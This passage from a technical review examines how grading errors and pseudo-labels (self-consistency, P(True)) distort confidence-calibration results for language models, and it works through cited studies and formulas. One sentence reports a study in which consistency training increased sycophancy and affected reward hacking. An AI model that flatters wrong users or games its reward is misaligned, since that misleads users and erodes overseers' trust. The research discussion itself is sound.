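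References can also be incomplete. One question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the reference gave only the end. When Feng and colleagues checked the reference lists for 52 questions, they found 11 partly wrong and could not tell whether 3 others were correct.

### Length affects both the score and the grade

Some confidence scores fall as answers get longer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Kim and Kang's geometric mean avoids this. F1 also falls with length, so a long correct answer is likely to have low confidence and also be marked wrong. This makes the confidence score look better at detecting errors than it is.

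Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared eight uncertainty methods using seven graders. Four open models answered each question from four datasets in one brief sentence. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Two baselines that ignore an answer's content and use only its number of tokens or characters were competitive when the grader used word overlap or embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but came last with language model graders.

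Santilli and colleagues collected four human judgments on each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B to find out which graders to trust. They used 150 answers each for TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google) and SimpleQA (short, hard factual questions). The graders that agreed best with people were a prompted 72-billion-parameter model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. A recall measure that ignores answer length came next. For F1 and one of the embedding measures, agreement depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between datasets.

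They also show why it matters whether grading errors depend on the score. Let u be the share of accepted answers that are really correct, and v the share of rejected answers that are really incorrect. If errors are independent of the score once we know whether the answer is correct, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (u + v − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With u = 0.95 and v = 0.70, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 are measured as 0.695 and 0.63. Every method's AUROC shrinks toward 0.5 by the same factor, so the better method still has the higher measured AUROC, given enough answers. If grading errors depend on the confidence score, the measured AUROC can be too high for one method and too low for another.

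The standard correction for wrong grades can make part of a calibrator's curve worse when the grader's error rate varies with the score. Suppose half of the answers have high scores and 90% of them are correct, while the other half have low scores and 50% are correct. The grader accepts 2% of incorrect answers in both groups. It accepts 95% of the correct answers with high scores but only 55% of those with low scores, many of which are long. Overall, it accepts 81% of correct answers.

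| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Share marked correct | 0.857 | 0.285 |
| Estimate after correcting with the pool's average error rates | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The correction raises the high group's estimated accuracy from slightly too low to 1 (the formula gives 1.06, capped at 1) and leaves the low group's estimate far too low. Estimating the grader's error rates separately for each group would recover both accuracies.

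Factors other than answer length can also affect both a model's confidence and the grader's errors, though length is the easiest to measure. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could lower a model's confidence and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. They also warn that using the same model to grade answers and compute the uncertainty score could correlate the errors in the grades with those in the score.

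*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) offers a possible way to handle biases that can be named. It treats a judge's preference for long answers, or for answers from its own model family, as miscalibration within a group, and recalibrates the judge so that its confidence is approximately right in every group at once. Naming a group gives a stronger guarantee than relying on a general representation of the text to capture it. The paper covers judges that choose the better of two answers. For graders that compare answers with references, the simplest equivalent would be to estimate error rates separately for short and long answers.

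### How a wrong grade tips a comparison

Grades also serve to choose between calibrators, often by keeping the one with the lowest Brier score. Feng and colleagues derive exactly how a wrong grade affects this choice. Suppose two rules give an answer the confidences p and q, and its true label is y. The difference between their squared errors is

(p − y)² − (q − y)² = p² − q² − 2y(p − q).

The label appears only in the last term. If a grader gives the answer the grade s instead of y, the difference therefore changes by

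−2(p − q)(s − y).

The average of this quantity over all answers is the shift in the Brier comparison. A negative shift favors the first rule.

In one example, an isotonic calibrator gives a correct answer a confidence of 0.72, while the model's stated confidence is 1.00. Exact match rejects the answer. The stated confidence has a squared error 0.08 lower than the calibrator's under the true label, but 0.48 higher under the wrong grade. The grading error therefore shifts the difference in squared error (calibrator minus stated confidence) by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56.

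A false rejection always favors the less confident rule, and a false acceptance favors the more confident one. Errors on answers where both rules give the same confidence have no effect. The overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether a grader will make the comparison misleading. False rejections on 10% of answers shift the comparison by 0.10 if one rule is 0.5 less confident than the other on those answers, but false rejections on 20% shift it by only 0.02 if the gap is 0.05.

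Language model graders can also grade the same answer differently on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces this random error but not the systematic error. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) averages over several language model graders, but Feng and colleagues note that this cannot remove errors the graders share, such as rejecting correct answers that the references omit.

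### Calibrators that looked better and did worse

The identity explains the result of a pilot study by Feng and colleagues. They drew 100 questions each from NQ-open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B, gave short answers and then, in a separate call, stated the probability that each answer was correct.

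They set aside 55 questions already used for development and fitted Platt and isotonic calibrators on 107 others. They then used 48 questions to choose among these calibrators, a constant and the uncalibrated scores, and tested the choices on 90. All the labels for fitting and choosing came from exact match. For each of the six combinations of dataset and model, they kept the candidate with the lowest Brier score, which was a Platt or isotonic calibrator in four cases and the constant in two.

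Two people labeled the 180 test answers only after that, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 115 answers correct, 26 incorrect, 37 refusals to answer, and 2 impossible to decide. When exact match graded the 141 answers judged correct or incorrect, the chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 lower (better) than that of raw stated confidence. With the human labels, their score was 0.103 higher (worse), with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.166.

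Against human labels, the chosen rules had a Brier score of 0.220 and raw confidence had a score of 0.117. Assigning every answer the true base rate of 82% would have scored 0.150, which is worse than raw confidence but better than the chosen rules.

Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 incorrect ones, so all its errors improved the less confident rule's score relative to the other's. The shift of 0.342 implies that the chosen rules were on average 0.50 less confident than the model on those 48 answers, which is unsurprising because the rules were learned from the same kind of labels. For DeepSeek's answers to NQ-open, the chosen constant had a Brier score of 0.302. A constant c has a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (c − p)², where p is the accuracy. The first term cannot exceed 0.25, so the constant was at least 0.22 away from the true accuracy.

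In use, the damage was mostly unnecessary abstention. The table compares the chosen rules with raw confidence when a system accepts only answers whose confidence is at or above a threshold. All figures are differences per 100 answers.

| Threshold | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −28.4 | −2.8 | −25.5 |
| 0.8 | −57.4 | −7.8 | −26.2 |
| 0.9 | −56.7 | −7.8 | +13.5 |

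Net benefit adds 1 for each correct answer accepted and subtracts t / (1 − t) for each wrong one, where t is the threshold. A wrong answer therefore cancels four correct ones at a threshold of 0.8 and nine at 0.9. At 0.9, the chosen rules' caution seems to increase net benefit by 13.5, but the interval runs from −26.8 to 61.7. The sign also depends on 19 answers with a raw confidence of exactly 0.9, since rejecting them changes the difference to −1.4.

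The chosen rules also ranked answers worse than raw confidence did. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that both approaches accepted about the same number of answers, the chosen rules accepted 17 wrong answers, compared with 11 for raw confidence.

The comparison changed sign because of the grades alone, since the answers and predictions stayed the same. But the grades may not explain the whole loss of 0.103, because each of the six choices was based on only about 16 answers, few enough for chance to matter, and the study did not fit calibrators to human labels for comparison. Only one of the six combinations had an interval that excluded zero on its own.

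A second study split 255 new questions into 120 for fitting, 45 for choosing and 90 for testing, and selected a single rule for all combinations. Selection by exact match gave the isotonic calibrator, which appeared 0.121 better than raw confidence. On 144 answers with human labels, it was 0.017 worse than raw confidence, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060 that includes zero. If the 32 refusals are counted as wrong answers, it is 0.051 worse and the interval excludes zero.

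With human labels, the Brier scores in this second study were 0.116 for raw confidence, 0.131 for Platt scaling, 0.133 for isotonic regression and 0.135 for the constant. About 89% of the answers were correct, so a constant equal to the true base rate would have scored about 0.10, better than all four. The loss from choosing the isotonic calibrator was small, but it was measured against rules that were also of little use on these questions.

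Feng and colleagues also tested whether it matters which answers a grader gets wrong. A language model grader with a five-point scale had led to the wrong choice of rule for Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA answers in every run. They shuffled its errors among answers with the same human label, which preserves the grader's error rates but breaks any link between errors and confidence. Only 8.2% of the shuffles led to the wrong choice, which suggests that the original errors were not class-conditional. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small group of answers, selected because the grader had failed on it.

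### Checking facts instead of references

References were also the main weakness of the language model graders that Feng and colleagues tried during development. One grader, which used the references to mark each answer correct or incorrect, wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66. Some graders could also decline to judge, and 79% to 89% of the answers they declined were correct. Leaving such answers out of a calibration set in effect selects by outcome, which makes the model being graded look less accurate than it is.

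Their own grader, FactForm, adds a source of facts:

1. A language model sees only the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A second call turns the results into a short factual note. The answer plays no part in this, so it cannot influence the evidence.
2. The grader receives the question, references, note and answer, and fills in a fixed form. The form records whether the answer commits to one thing, whether it matches a reference and, if not, whether the note supports or contradicts it. If an answer differs from the references and the note is silent, the grader uses its own knowledge.
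3. A program turns the form into a score. A reference match or support from the note gives 1, and a contradiction gives 0. A false statement about the thing asked reduces the score to a quarter.
4. The final grade is 90% this score and 10% the grader's own estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

For "Columbus", the answer differs from the reference but the note supports it, so the grade is 1.

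The test used 998 answers from EVOUNA, a collection of answers to NQ and TriviaQA questions by five systems, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and New Bing. Feng and colleagues fixed the grader and the success criteria in advance. People then labeled 400 of the answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the reference answers. The 400 consisted of all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three language model graders, and 233 chosen at random from the rest. Inverse-probability weights restored the original mix.

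The table gives the results for the 384 answers that people judged correct or incorrect. For a grader that outputs only 0 or 1, the first two columns of figures are its false-accept and false-reject rates. For the other graders, they are the average grade of incorrect answers and 1 minus the average grade of correct answers. The last two columns, which are not from the study, use the formula for class-conditional noise to give the accuracy each grader would measure if the true accuracy were 90% or 50%.

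| Grader | Error on incorrect answers | Error on correct answers | AUROC | 90% appears as | 50% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.584 | 16% | 9% |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.806 | 31% | 20% |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.829 | 65% | 39% |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.854 | 80% | 62% |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.850 | 78% | 58% |
| Language model, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.930 | 76% | 46% |
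| Language model, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.921 | 75% | 45% |
| Language model, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.894 | 72% | 41% |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.985 | 83% | 50% |

At 90%, BEM appears accurate only because its two kinds of error partly cancel. Exact match rejected 82% of correct answers, compared with 42% in the pilot. A likely reason is that the pilot's prompt asked for concise answers, while chat systems often reply in full sentences.

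FactForm met all its criteria. Its two errors averaged 0.077, against 0.112 for the best of the other graders, because it rejected fewer correct answers. But it accepted more wrong answers than the grader with a simple verdict. For instance, it accepted 9 as the Beaufort number of a gale, when the right answer was 8, because the note loosely described a gale as forces 8 and 9. It also gave "New Zealand Cricket" a grade near zero.

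FactForm's advantage depends on the references and the grading model. On answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA, FactForm's average error was 0.156, while the language model graders' errors ranged from 0.316 to 0.346. On answers labeled correct, the grader that gives a simple verdict had a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244. These results use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the grading model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, on the 285 answers that every grader scored, FactForm's error was 0.071 and the others' were about 0.05, a difference within the margin of error. FactForm also costs about four times as much, $0.0034 per answer against $0.0008.

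Better grades did not clearly lead to better choices of calibrator. On the pilot and second-study answers, choosing by FactForm's grades gave the same rule as choosing by human labels, but those answers had influenced FactForm's design. In a separate check, Qwen3-8B rated its confidence in the 998 EVOUNA answers. Against human labels, Platt scaling had a slightly better Brier score than isotonic regression (0.208 versus 0.210). Grades from FactForm and six of the eight other graders led to isotonic regression. The other two, exact match and token F1, led to a much worse choice, a constant that scored about 0.25. Raw confidence also scored about 0.25, so calibrators fitted to EVOUNA's reference-based labels clearly improved on it here.

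### Why some audits find few errors

In other comparisons, language model graders agreed with human labels much more often. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader with two human annotators on 400 short answers from five datasets. It agreed with one annotator on 98.8% of the answers and with the other on 96.2%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 97.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote half of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the other half, and they found no sign that the grader favored its own.

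Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, audited Qwen3-32B's grades of answers to factual questions. Among 200 answers, they found one grading error, in which the model confused the names of two South African football stadiums. String matching had flagged 19 grades as suspicious, but 18 of those were correct. In a second audit, they started with 500 TriviaQA answers, of which 286 exactly matched a reference answer or an alias. They checked the grades of the other 214 and confirmed 210.

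An older comparison by Kapoor and colleagues was less favorable. They graded Llama 2 13B's answers in five MMLU subjects by hand and compared the resulting accuracy with the estimates from three automatic graders. Containment was off by 16.8 percentage points on average, GPT-3.5 by 8.7 and GPT-4 by 4.5. GPT-4 was off by 14.5 points in philosophy but by less than 4 in every other subject. False acceptances and false rejections cancel in these gaps, so the share of wrong grades is at least as large and may be much larger. To save money, Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade open-ended answers in their main experiments.

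Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what the human annotators had to decide. Chauhan and colleagues had them compare each answer with the reference, and Santilli and colleagues told theirs to ignore their own knowledge. If the reference wrongly gives Cleveland as Ohio's largest city, such annotators and a language model grader will both reject the correct answer, "Columbus", and the audit will count this as agreement. Feng and colleagues' annotators instead looked up the facts.

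This effect can be large, as EVOUNA's own labels show, since they record agreement with the references. Feng and colleagues estimate, after weighting, that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, and about 4% of those marked correct are not. In their sample, about 22% of all factually correct answers are therefore marked incorrect, and a grader that closely matches these labels can reject a similar share. The language model graders did slightly better, rejecting 16% to 20% of correct answers.

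False rejections are also more common in this sample than they would be among an accurate model's answers, because EVOUNA marks about half of the sample incorrect. If it marked only a fifth incorrect, the same percentages would imply that it rejects about 7% of correct answers.

The first audit by Xi and colleagues could also miss errors of this kind because they reviewed only 10 answers besides the 34 that string matching had flagged. When a reference is out of date, string matching and the language model will usually both reject a correct answer, so the answer isn't flagged. The second audit covered every answer that did not exactly match a reference, and its one clear false rejection came from a defective reference.

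Agreement also varies with the type of answer. In the audit by Chauhan and colleagues, the annotators agreed on 98.8% of answers to mathematics problems, where the answer is usually unambiguous, but on 92.5% of answers to HotpotQA questions. Agreement rates for short answers may not hold for long ones. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement between language models and human markers depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. The models' stated confidence in their marks was nearly constant and did not reveal which marks were furthest off, so it could not have been used to filter out bad marks.

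Even a low grader error rate can matter when the model being calibrated is usually right, because a calibrator learns most from the model's rare errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 94% of the questions correctly on BigMath, one of the mathematics sets that Chauhan and colleagues used. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of those correct answers and made no other errors, about a quarter of the answers marked incorrect would be correct.

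Xi and colleagues caution that a low error rate does not show that grading errors are independent of confidence. A low rate does limit the harm from any dependence. By the Brier identity, wrong grades can shift the difference between two methods' Brier scores by at most twice the share of wrong grades, because two confidences never differ by more than 1. In the audit of 500 TriviaQA answers, fewer than 1% of the grades were clearly or arguably wrong, so the shift could be at most 0.02. On this dataset, Xi and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.184 for stated confidence and 0.081 for a classifier that uses the model's internal activations, a gap too large for such errors to reverse. In the pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact match graded 34% of the answers wrongly, so the shift could have been as large as 0.68.

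## Agreement and self-evaluation in place of labels

Graders need reference answers or facts to check against, but a new kind of question may have neither. The model's own outputs can then supply pseudo-labels, which replace correctness labels and don't require knowing the right answer. Most pseudo-labels come from agreement between repeated answers to the same question or from the model's evaluation of its own answer.

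### What a calibrator fitted to pseudo-labels approaches

| Pseudo-label | Value for an answer | What a flexible calibrator approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer matches the most common sampled answer, otherwise 0 | The share of answers at that score that match the majority |
| Self-consistency | The share of sampled answers that agree with it | The average self-consistency at that score |
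| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "true" when asked about the answer | The average P(True) at that score |

In each case, the calibrator approaches the expected value of the pseudo-label at a given score. This equals P(correct | score) only if the pseudo-label is right on average at that score. With majority voting, this requires wrong answers that match the majority to be as common as right answers that don't. Suppose that of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, 60 are right and match the majority, 15 are wrong and match it, 5 are right but outvoted, and 20 are wrong and outvoted. The calibrator then gives 0.75, but the accuracy is 0.65.

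Unanimous errors are the hardest case. Suppose a model answers 200 questions ten times each, gives the same answer all ten times on every question, and is right on 170 of them. The majority vote labels all 200 answers correct, so the calibrator assigns them a confidence of 1.00 when their accuracy is 0.85. Using self-consistency as the target gives the same result, because agreement is 10/10 on every question. As with wrong grades, adding more questions does not remove the error, and testing the calibrator against the vote does not reveal it.

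The corrections for wrong grades do not help either. If we treat the vote as a grader, it accepts every answer in this group, correct or incorrect, so a = b = 1 and the formula (share accepted − a) / (b − a) becomes 0/0.

P(True) can do better here because it can vary between answers that are equally consistent. If it averages 0.9 on the 170 right answers and 0.5 on the 30 wrong ones, its overall average is 0.84, close to the true accuracy of 0.85. If it averages 0.95 on both, the calibrator gives 0.95, which is too high. To check the calibrator's output, one could grade 50 random answers from the 200, which would give an estimate of accuracy with a standard error of 0.05.

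### How often models repeat a wrong answer

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that Gemma 3 4B's majority answer across ten samples was wrong on 893 of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. A calibrator fitted with the majority vote as the label would give every majority answer a confidence of 1.00, though only 55% were right. All ten samples were right on 963 questions and all ten were wrong on 729. The study does not report how often the ten wrong samples gave the same answer. If they did so on a third of those 729 questions, unanimous answers would be right 80% of the time. If they did so on all 729, unanimous answers would be right 57% of the time.

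In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if it is the model's most likely answer and fifteen random samples all have the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on SciQ and TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Agreement therefore misses a larger share of errors in larger models.

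Tan and colleagues also tested how well several scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the sampled answers varies, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low figures are partly due to the definition, since self-consistent errors are selected for having samples that agree. P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors (0.53 to 0.75) than on inconsistent ones (0.67 to 0.85), but it still provided some information that agreement did not.

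A second model can expose some of these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But agreement between models does not guarantee calibration. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combines several models' answers without labels and reaches 76.9% accuracy, but with a mean confidence of 0.991 and an ECE of 0.223. Its models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent.

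A short calculation shows when agreement overstates accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and two wrong answers to it coincide with probability C. Two samples then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²·C.

The expected agreement between two sampled answers exceeds the model's accuracy p only if C, the probability that two wrong answers match, is greater than p / (1 − p). This is impossible when the model is right at least half the time. For p = 0.8, agreement is between 0.64 and 0.68, so self-consistency understates the accuracy of a sampled answer. For p = 0.2, it overstates accuracy if C is above 0.25.

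In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured C for two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column applies the formula to a question the model gets right 20% of the time.

| Dataset | C without reasoning | C with reasoning | Agreement with reasoning, if accuracy is 0.20 |
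|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (open-ended mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.20 |
| AIME (open-ended mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.21 |
| MATH-500 (open-ended mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.37 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.52 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.53 |

Reasoning raised C for both models on all five datasets. It also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. With reasoning, the models were wrong less often but repeated their errors more.

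Multiple-choice questions are the worst case for agreement because they offer few wrong answers. Althoubi cites an extreme example from Ding: GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where its agreement was above 0.8. The exact figure is uncertain because the data came from runs that students submitted separately, without recorded model versions. Some of the agreement also depended on an option's position instead of its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29.

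### One agreement check per question

Measuring self-consistency accurately takes many samples per question, but a calibrator only needs its average at each score. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use this to fit a calibrator with two answers per question:

1. Generate one answer to each unlabeled question and compute its confidence score.
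2. Generate a second, independent answer and record 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't.
3. Fit isotonic regression from the score to these records.

Once the calibrator is fitted, a new question needs only one answer. If 70 of 100 calibration answers with similar scores agree with a second answer to the same question, the calibrator estimates an average self-consistency of 0.70 for that group, but it does not give a precise value for any single question.

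Spreading the samples over many questions also gives a more precise estimate. Suppose three quarters of the questions have a self-consistency of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, for an average of 0.70. With 200 answers, two for each of 100 questions, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.046. With twenty answers for each of ten questions, the standard error rises to 0.112 because the estimate depends more on which questions are sampled.

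The method has a guarantee for any fixed score and any distribution of questions, provided that later questions come from the same distribution. With n calibration questions, the average gap between the calibrator's output and the true self-consistency at that output is at most a constant times √(ln n) / n^(1/6). This bound shrinks slowly. With a constant of 1, it would still be 0.90 at 400 questions, and Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that it is not tight at the sample sizes they used.

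The guarantee covers only agreement. The calibration error for correctness is at most the calibration error for agreement plus the average gap between self-consistency and accuracy at each output. For the 200 unanimous questions, the agreement error is 0 and the average gap is 0.15, and adding unlabeled questions cannot reduce that gap.

Zollo and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model and dataset. Nine reasoning models answered two sets of mathematics problems, and six of them also answered three sets of factual questions. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, 400 for calibration and 600 for testing. They calibrated token probabilities. They also trained a new score to predict agreement from the model's internal activations, then calibrated that score on separate questions. The last row of the table, which is not from the study, shows how a constant confidence equal to each combination's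 true accuracy would score, based on the published accuracies.

| Confidence | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncalibrated | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, calibrated on agreement | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Learned score, calibrated on agreement | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Learned score, trained and calibrated on correctness labels | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
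| Self-consistency of 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Constant at the true accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.5 |

Calibrating on agreement cut the ECE of token probabilities by more than half without using any labels. Its Brier score of 0.167 is barely better than the 0.170 from a constant confidence based on each model's accuracy, so most of the gain came from getting the average confidence right. That is still useful, because calibrating on agreement doesn't require knowing the accuracy. The learned score also helps somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, but much less than drawing 100 samples per question does.

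The calibrated methods are too close to rank on mathematics. Each of the 12 bins used to compute ECE holds about 50 test answers, and without a correction for noise, even a perfectly calibrated but nearly constant predictor would have a measured ECE of about 0.04.

On factual questions, the calibrators fitted to agreement had a lower ECE than self-consistency. This is probably because a weak score groups questions where agreement overstates accuracy with questions where it understates it, so the two errors partly cancel. A better score would separate those questions and reveal more of the error. Grading errors may also account for some of the 0.144, because the study graded these answers by containment in either direction.

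### Weighting agreement by P(True)

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, combine the two kinds of pseudo-label and train the model itself on the result. For each question, they sample several answers, compute P(True) for each sample, and give every distinct answer the target

sum of P(True) over samples with that answer / sum of P(True) over all samples.

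If seven of ten samples give answer A with a P(True) of 0.9 each, and three give B with 0.5 each, the target for A is 6.3 / 7.8 = 0.81 instead of the unweighted 0.70. When all the samples agree, the weighting has no effect because the numerator and denominator are the same, so the target is 1 even if the model gives every sample only a 10% chance of being true. Self-Calibration therefore can't use a low P(True) to reduce the target when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

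They fine-tuned three models on 2,000 questions from each of nine datasets so that P(True) would match these targets. No step used the reference answers. ECE fell in all 18 combinations of three models and six test sets, and AUROC rose in 13. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.038 on GSM8K and from 0.279 to 0.097 on Object Counting, which was not used in training.

The largest reductions were for Qwen2.5-7B, whose raw score was so poorly calibrated that almost any reasonable target would have improved it. On GSM8K, the model was right 89% of the time but had an ECE of 0.874, which is possible only if its P(True) was close to zero for most answers.

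The training also changes the answers, because it teaches the model to reproduce its own high-confidence responses. Accuracy usually rose, for example from 44% to 52% for Llama on MathQA. But such training can also reinforce faults the model shows consistently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven related methods and found that they usually increased sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), though they generally reduced reward hacking.

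### Training at test time on P(True)

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use P(True) without agreement. Their method, SECL, adjusts the confidence that a model states while the model is in use:

1. A change detector monitors the entropy of the model's output. When the questions seem to have changed, training starts and covers the next 50 questions.
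2. The original, unmodified model computes P(True) for its answer and for several alternatives, which are the other options or four wrong answers that the model generates. The target is the answer's P(True)^(1/τ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the candidates, where τ is a temperature.
3. If the target and the stated confidence differ by more than one tenth-wide bin, a small LoRA update moves the stated confidence toward the target. Each update aims for half the gap, with the gap capped at 0.15.

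The alternatives in step 2 matter because models tend to call any plausible answer true. With τ = 0.7, an answer with a P(True) of 0.9 gets a target of 0.85 if the four alternatives have 0.1 each, but only 0.37 if they have 0.5 each. (The formula is from the paper's appendix. The main text has a version that could not exceed 0.51 with these settings.)

Hedna and colleagues ran four small models on 2,000 questions from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, in that order. Training covered only 6% to 26% of the questions. The last column again gives the result of always predicting the model's true accuracy as the confidence.

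| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE and AUROC of the P(True) target | ECE and AUROC after training | Brier score after training | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065, 0.694 | 0.050, 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120, 0.718 | 0.083, 0.643 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141, 0.650 | 0.056, 0.548 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
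| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154, 0.675 | 0.110, 0.521 | 0.251 | 0.223 |

After training, the stated confidence had a lower ECE than the target for all four models. Hedna and colleagues present this as surpassing the training signal, but the stated confidence was much worse than the target at ranking answers. Its Brier score was slightly better than the constant's for the two Llama models and worse for the other two. The target is more useful for deciding which answers to trust, though it requires several extra model calls per question.

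SECL needs no labels during training, but its settings appear to depend on them. Hedna and colleagues chose τ separately for each model in exploratory runs, and each chosen value had the lowest ECE of the five they report. Computing ECE requires labels. Depending on τ, the target's ECE for Llama 3.2-3B ranged from 0.065 to 0.247. For a fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, no value of τ made the target better calibrated than stated confidence, and a user without labels would not know whether their own model had the same problem.

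### Why self-consistency did so much worse as a target

Hedna and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2-3B on self-consistency, the share of ten samples that give the most common answer, with all other settings unchanged. ECE rose from 0.170 before training to 0.432, whereas training on P(True) lowered it to 0.050. The raw scores used as targets, however, had similar ECEs, 0.093 for self-consistency and 0.065 for P(True), and self-consistency had the better AUROC (0.728 against 0.694) and Brier score.

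They attribute the model's ECE of 0.432 to self-consistency being overconfident and the model inheriting its target's calibration. But exact inheritance would give an ECE near 0.093. Part of the gap arises because the two ECEs are measured on different answers. The 0.093 goes with an accuracy of 62.4%, apparently that of the majority answer, while SECL trains the confidence of a single answer, which was right 56.4% of the time in this run. Mean self-consistency can be at most 0.624 + 0.093 = 0.717, so copying it exactly would make the model overconfident by at most about 0.15 on average.

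Overconfidence alone cannot explain the result. Stated confidence in SECL cannot exceed 0.95, so a model with an accuracy of 0.564 that was overconfident throughout would have an ECE of at most 0.95 − 0.564 = 0.386. Even stating 0.95 for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.395, but the trained model's was 0.470. Training must therefore also have left many right answers with low confidence. The AUROC of 0.443, which is below chance, also suggests this.

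SECL's capped updates may have increased the error. Suppose 60% of questions have a self-consistency of 1.0 and 40% have 0.3, and the model states about the same confidence for all of them. Training with ordinary squared error would bring that confidence to the mean, 0.72. With the cap, a distant target has no more influence than one 0.15 away, so the confidence moves toward the larger group's target until it is within one bin of it, at about 0.80. P(True) targets are spread more evenly, so the cap distorts them less. This effect is still too small to produce an ECE of 0.432.

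The comparison is therefore weak evidence against agreement as a target. It covers one model, and something in the training seems to have failed for reasons other than the quality of the target. Huang and colleagues and Zollo and colleagues both reduced ECE with targets based on agreement. Both methods compute the target for the answer being scored, so an answer that most samples contradict gets a low target. SECL computes its self-consistency target for the question, so a minority answer can receive the majority's high share. Repeating the run with each answer's own share, and without the cap, would show how much these choices matter.

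### A preregistered failure that used gold answers

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes another attempt to train a model to state its self-consistency. The study registered its plan before the evaluation and used the 2,000 TriviaQA questions described above to fine-tune Gemma 3 4B to give the majority answer followed by a confidence. The attempt failed. On 1,000 other questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the share of answers with near-maximum confidence rose from 97.7% to 98.4%.

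A filter meant to avoid teaching the model wrong answers caused the failure. It kept only the 1,107 questions whose majority answer was correct. For 963 of these (87%), all ten samples were correct and the target confidence was 95%. The model had almost no examples of low confidence, so it learned to state 95% for nearly everything.

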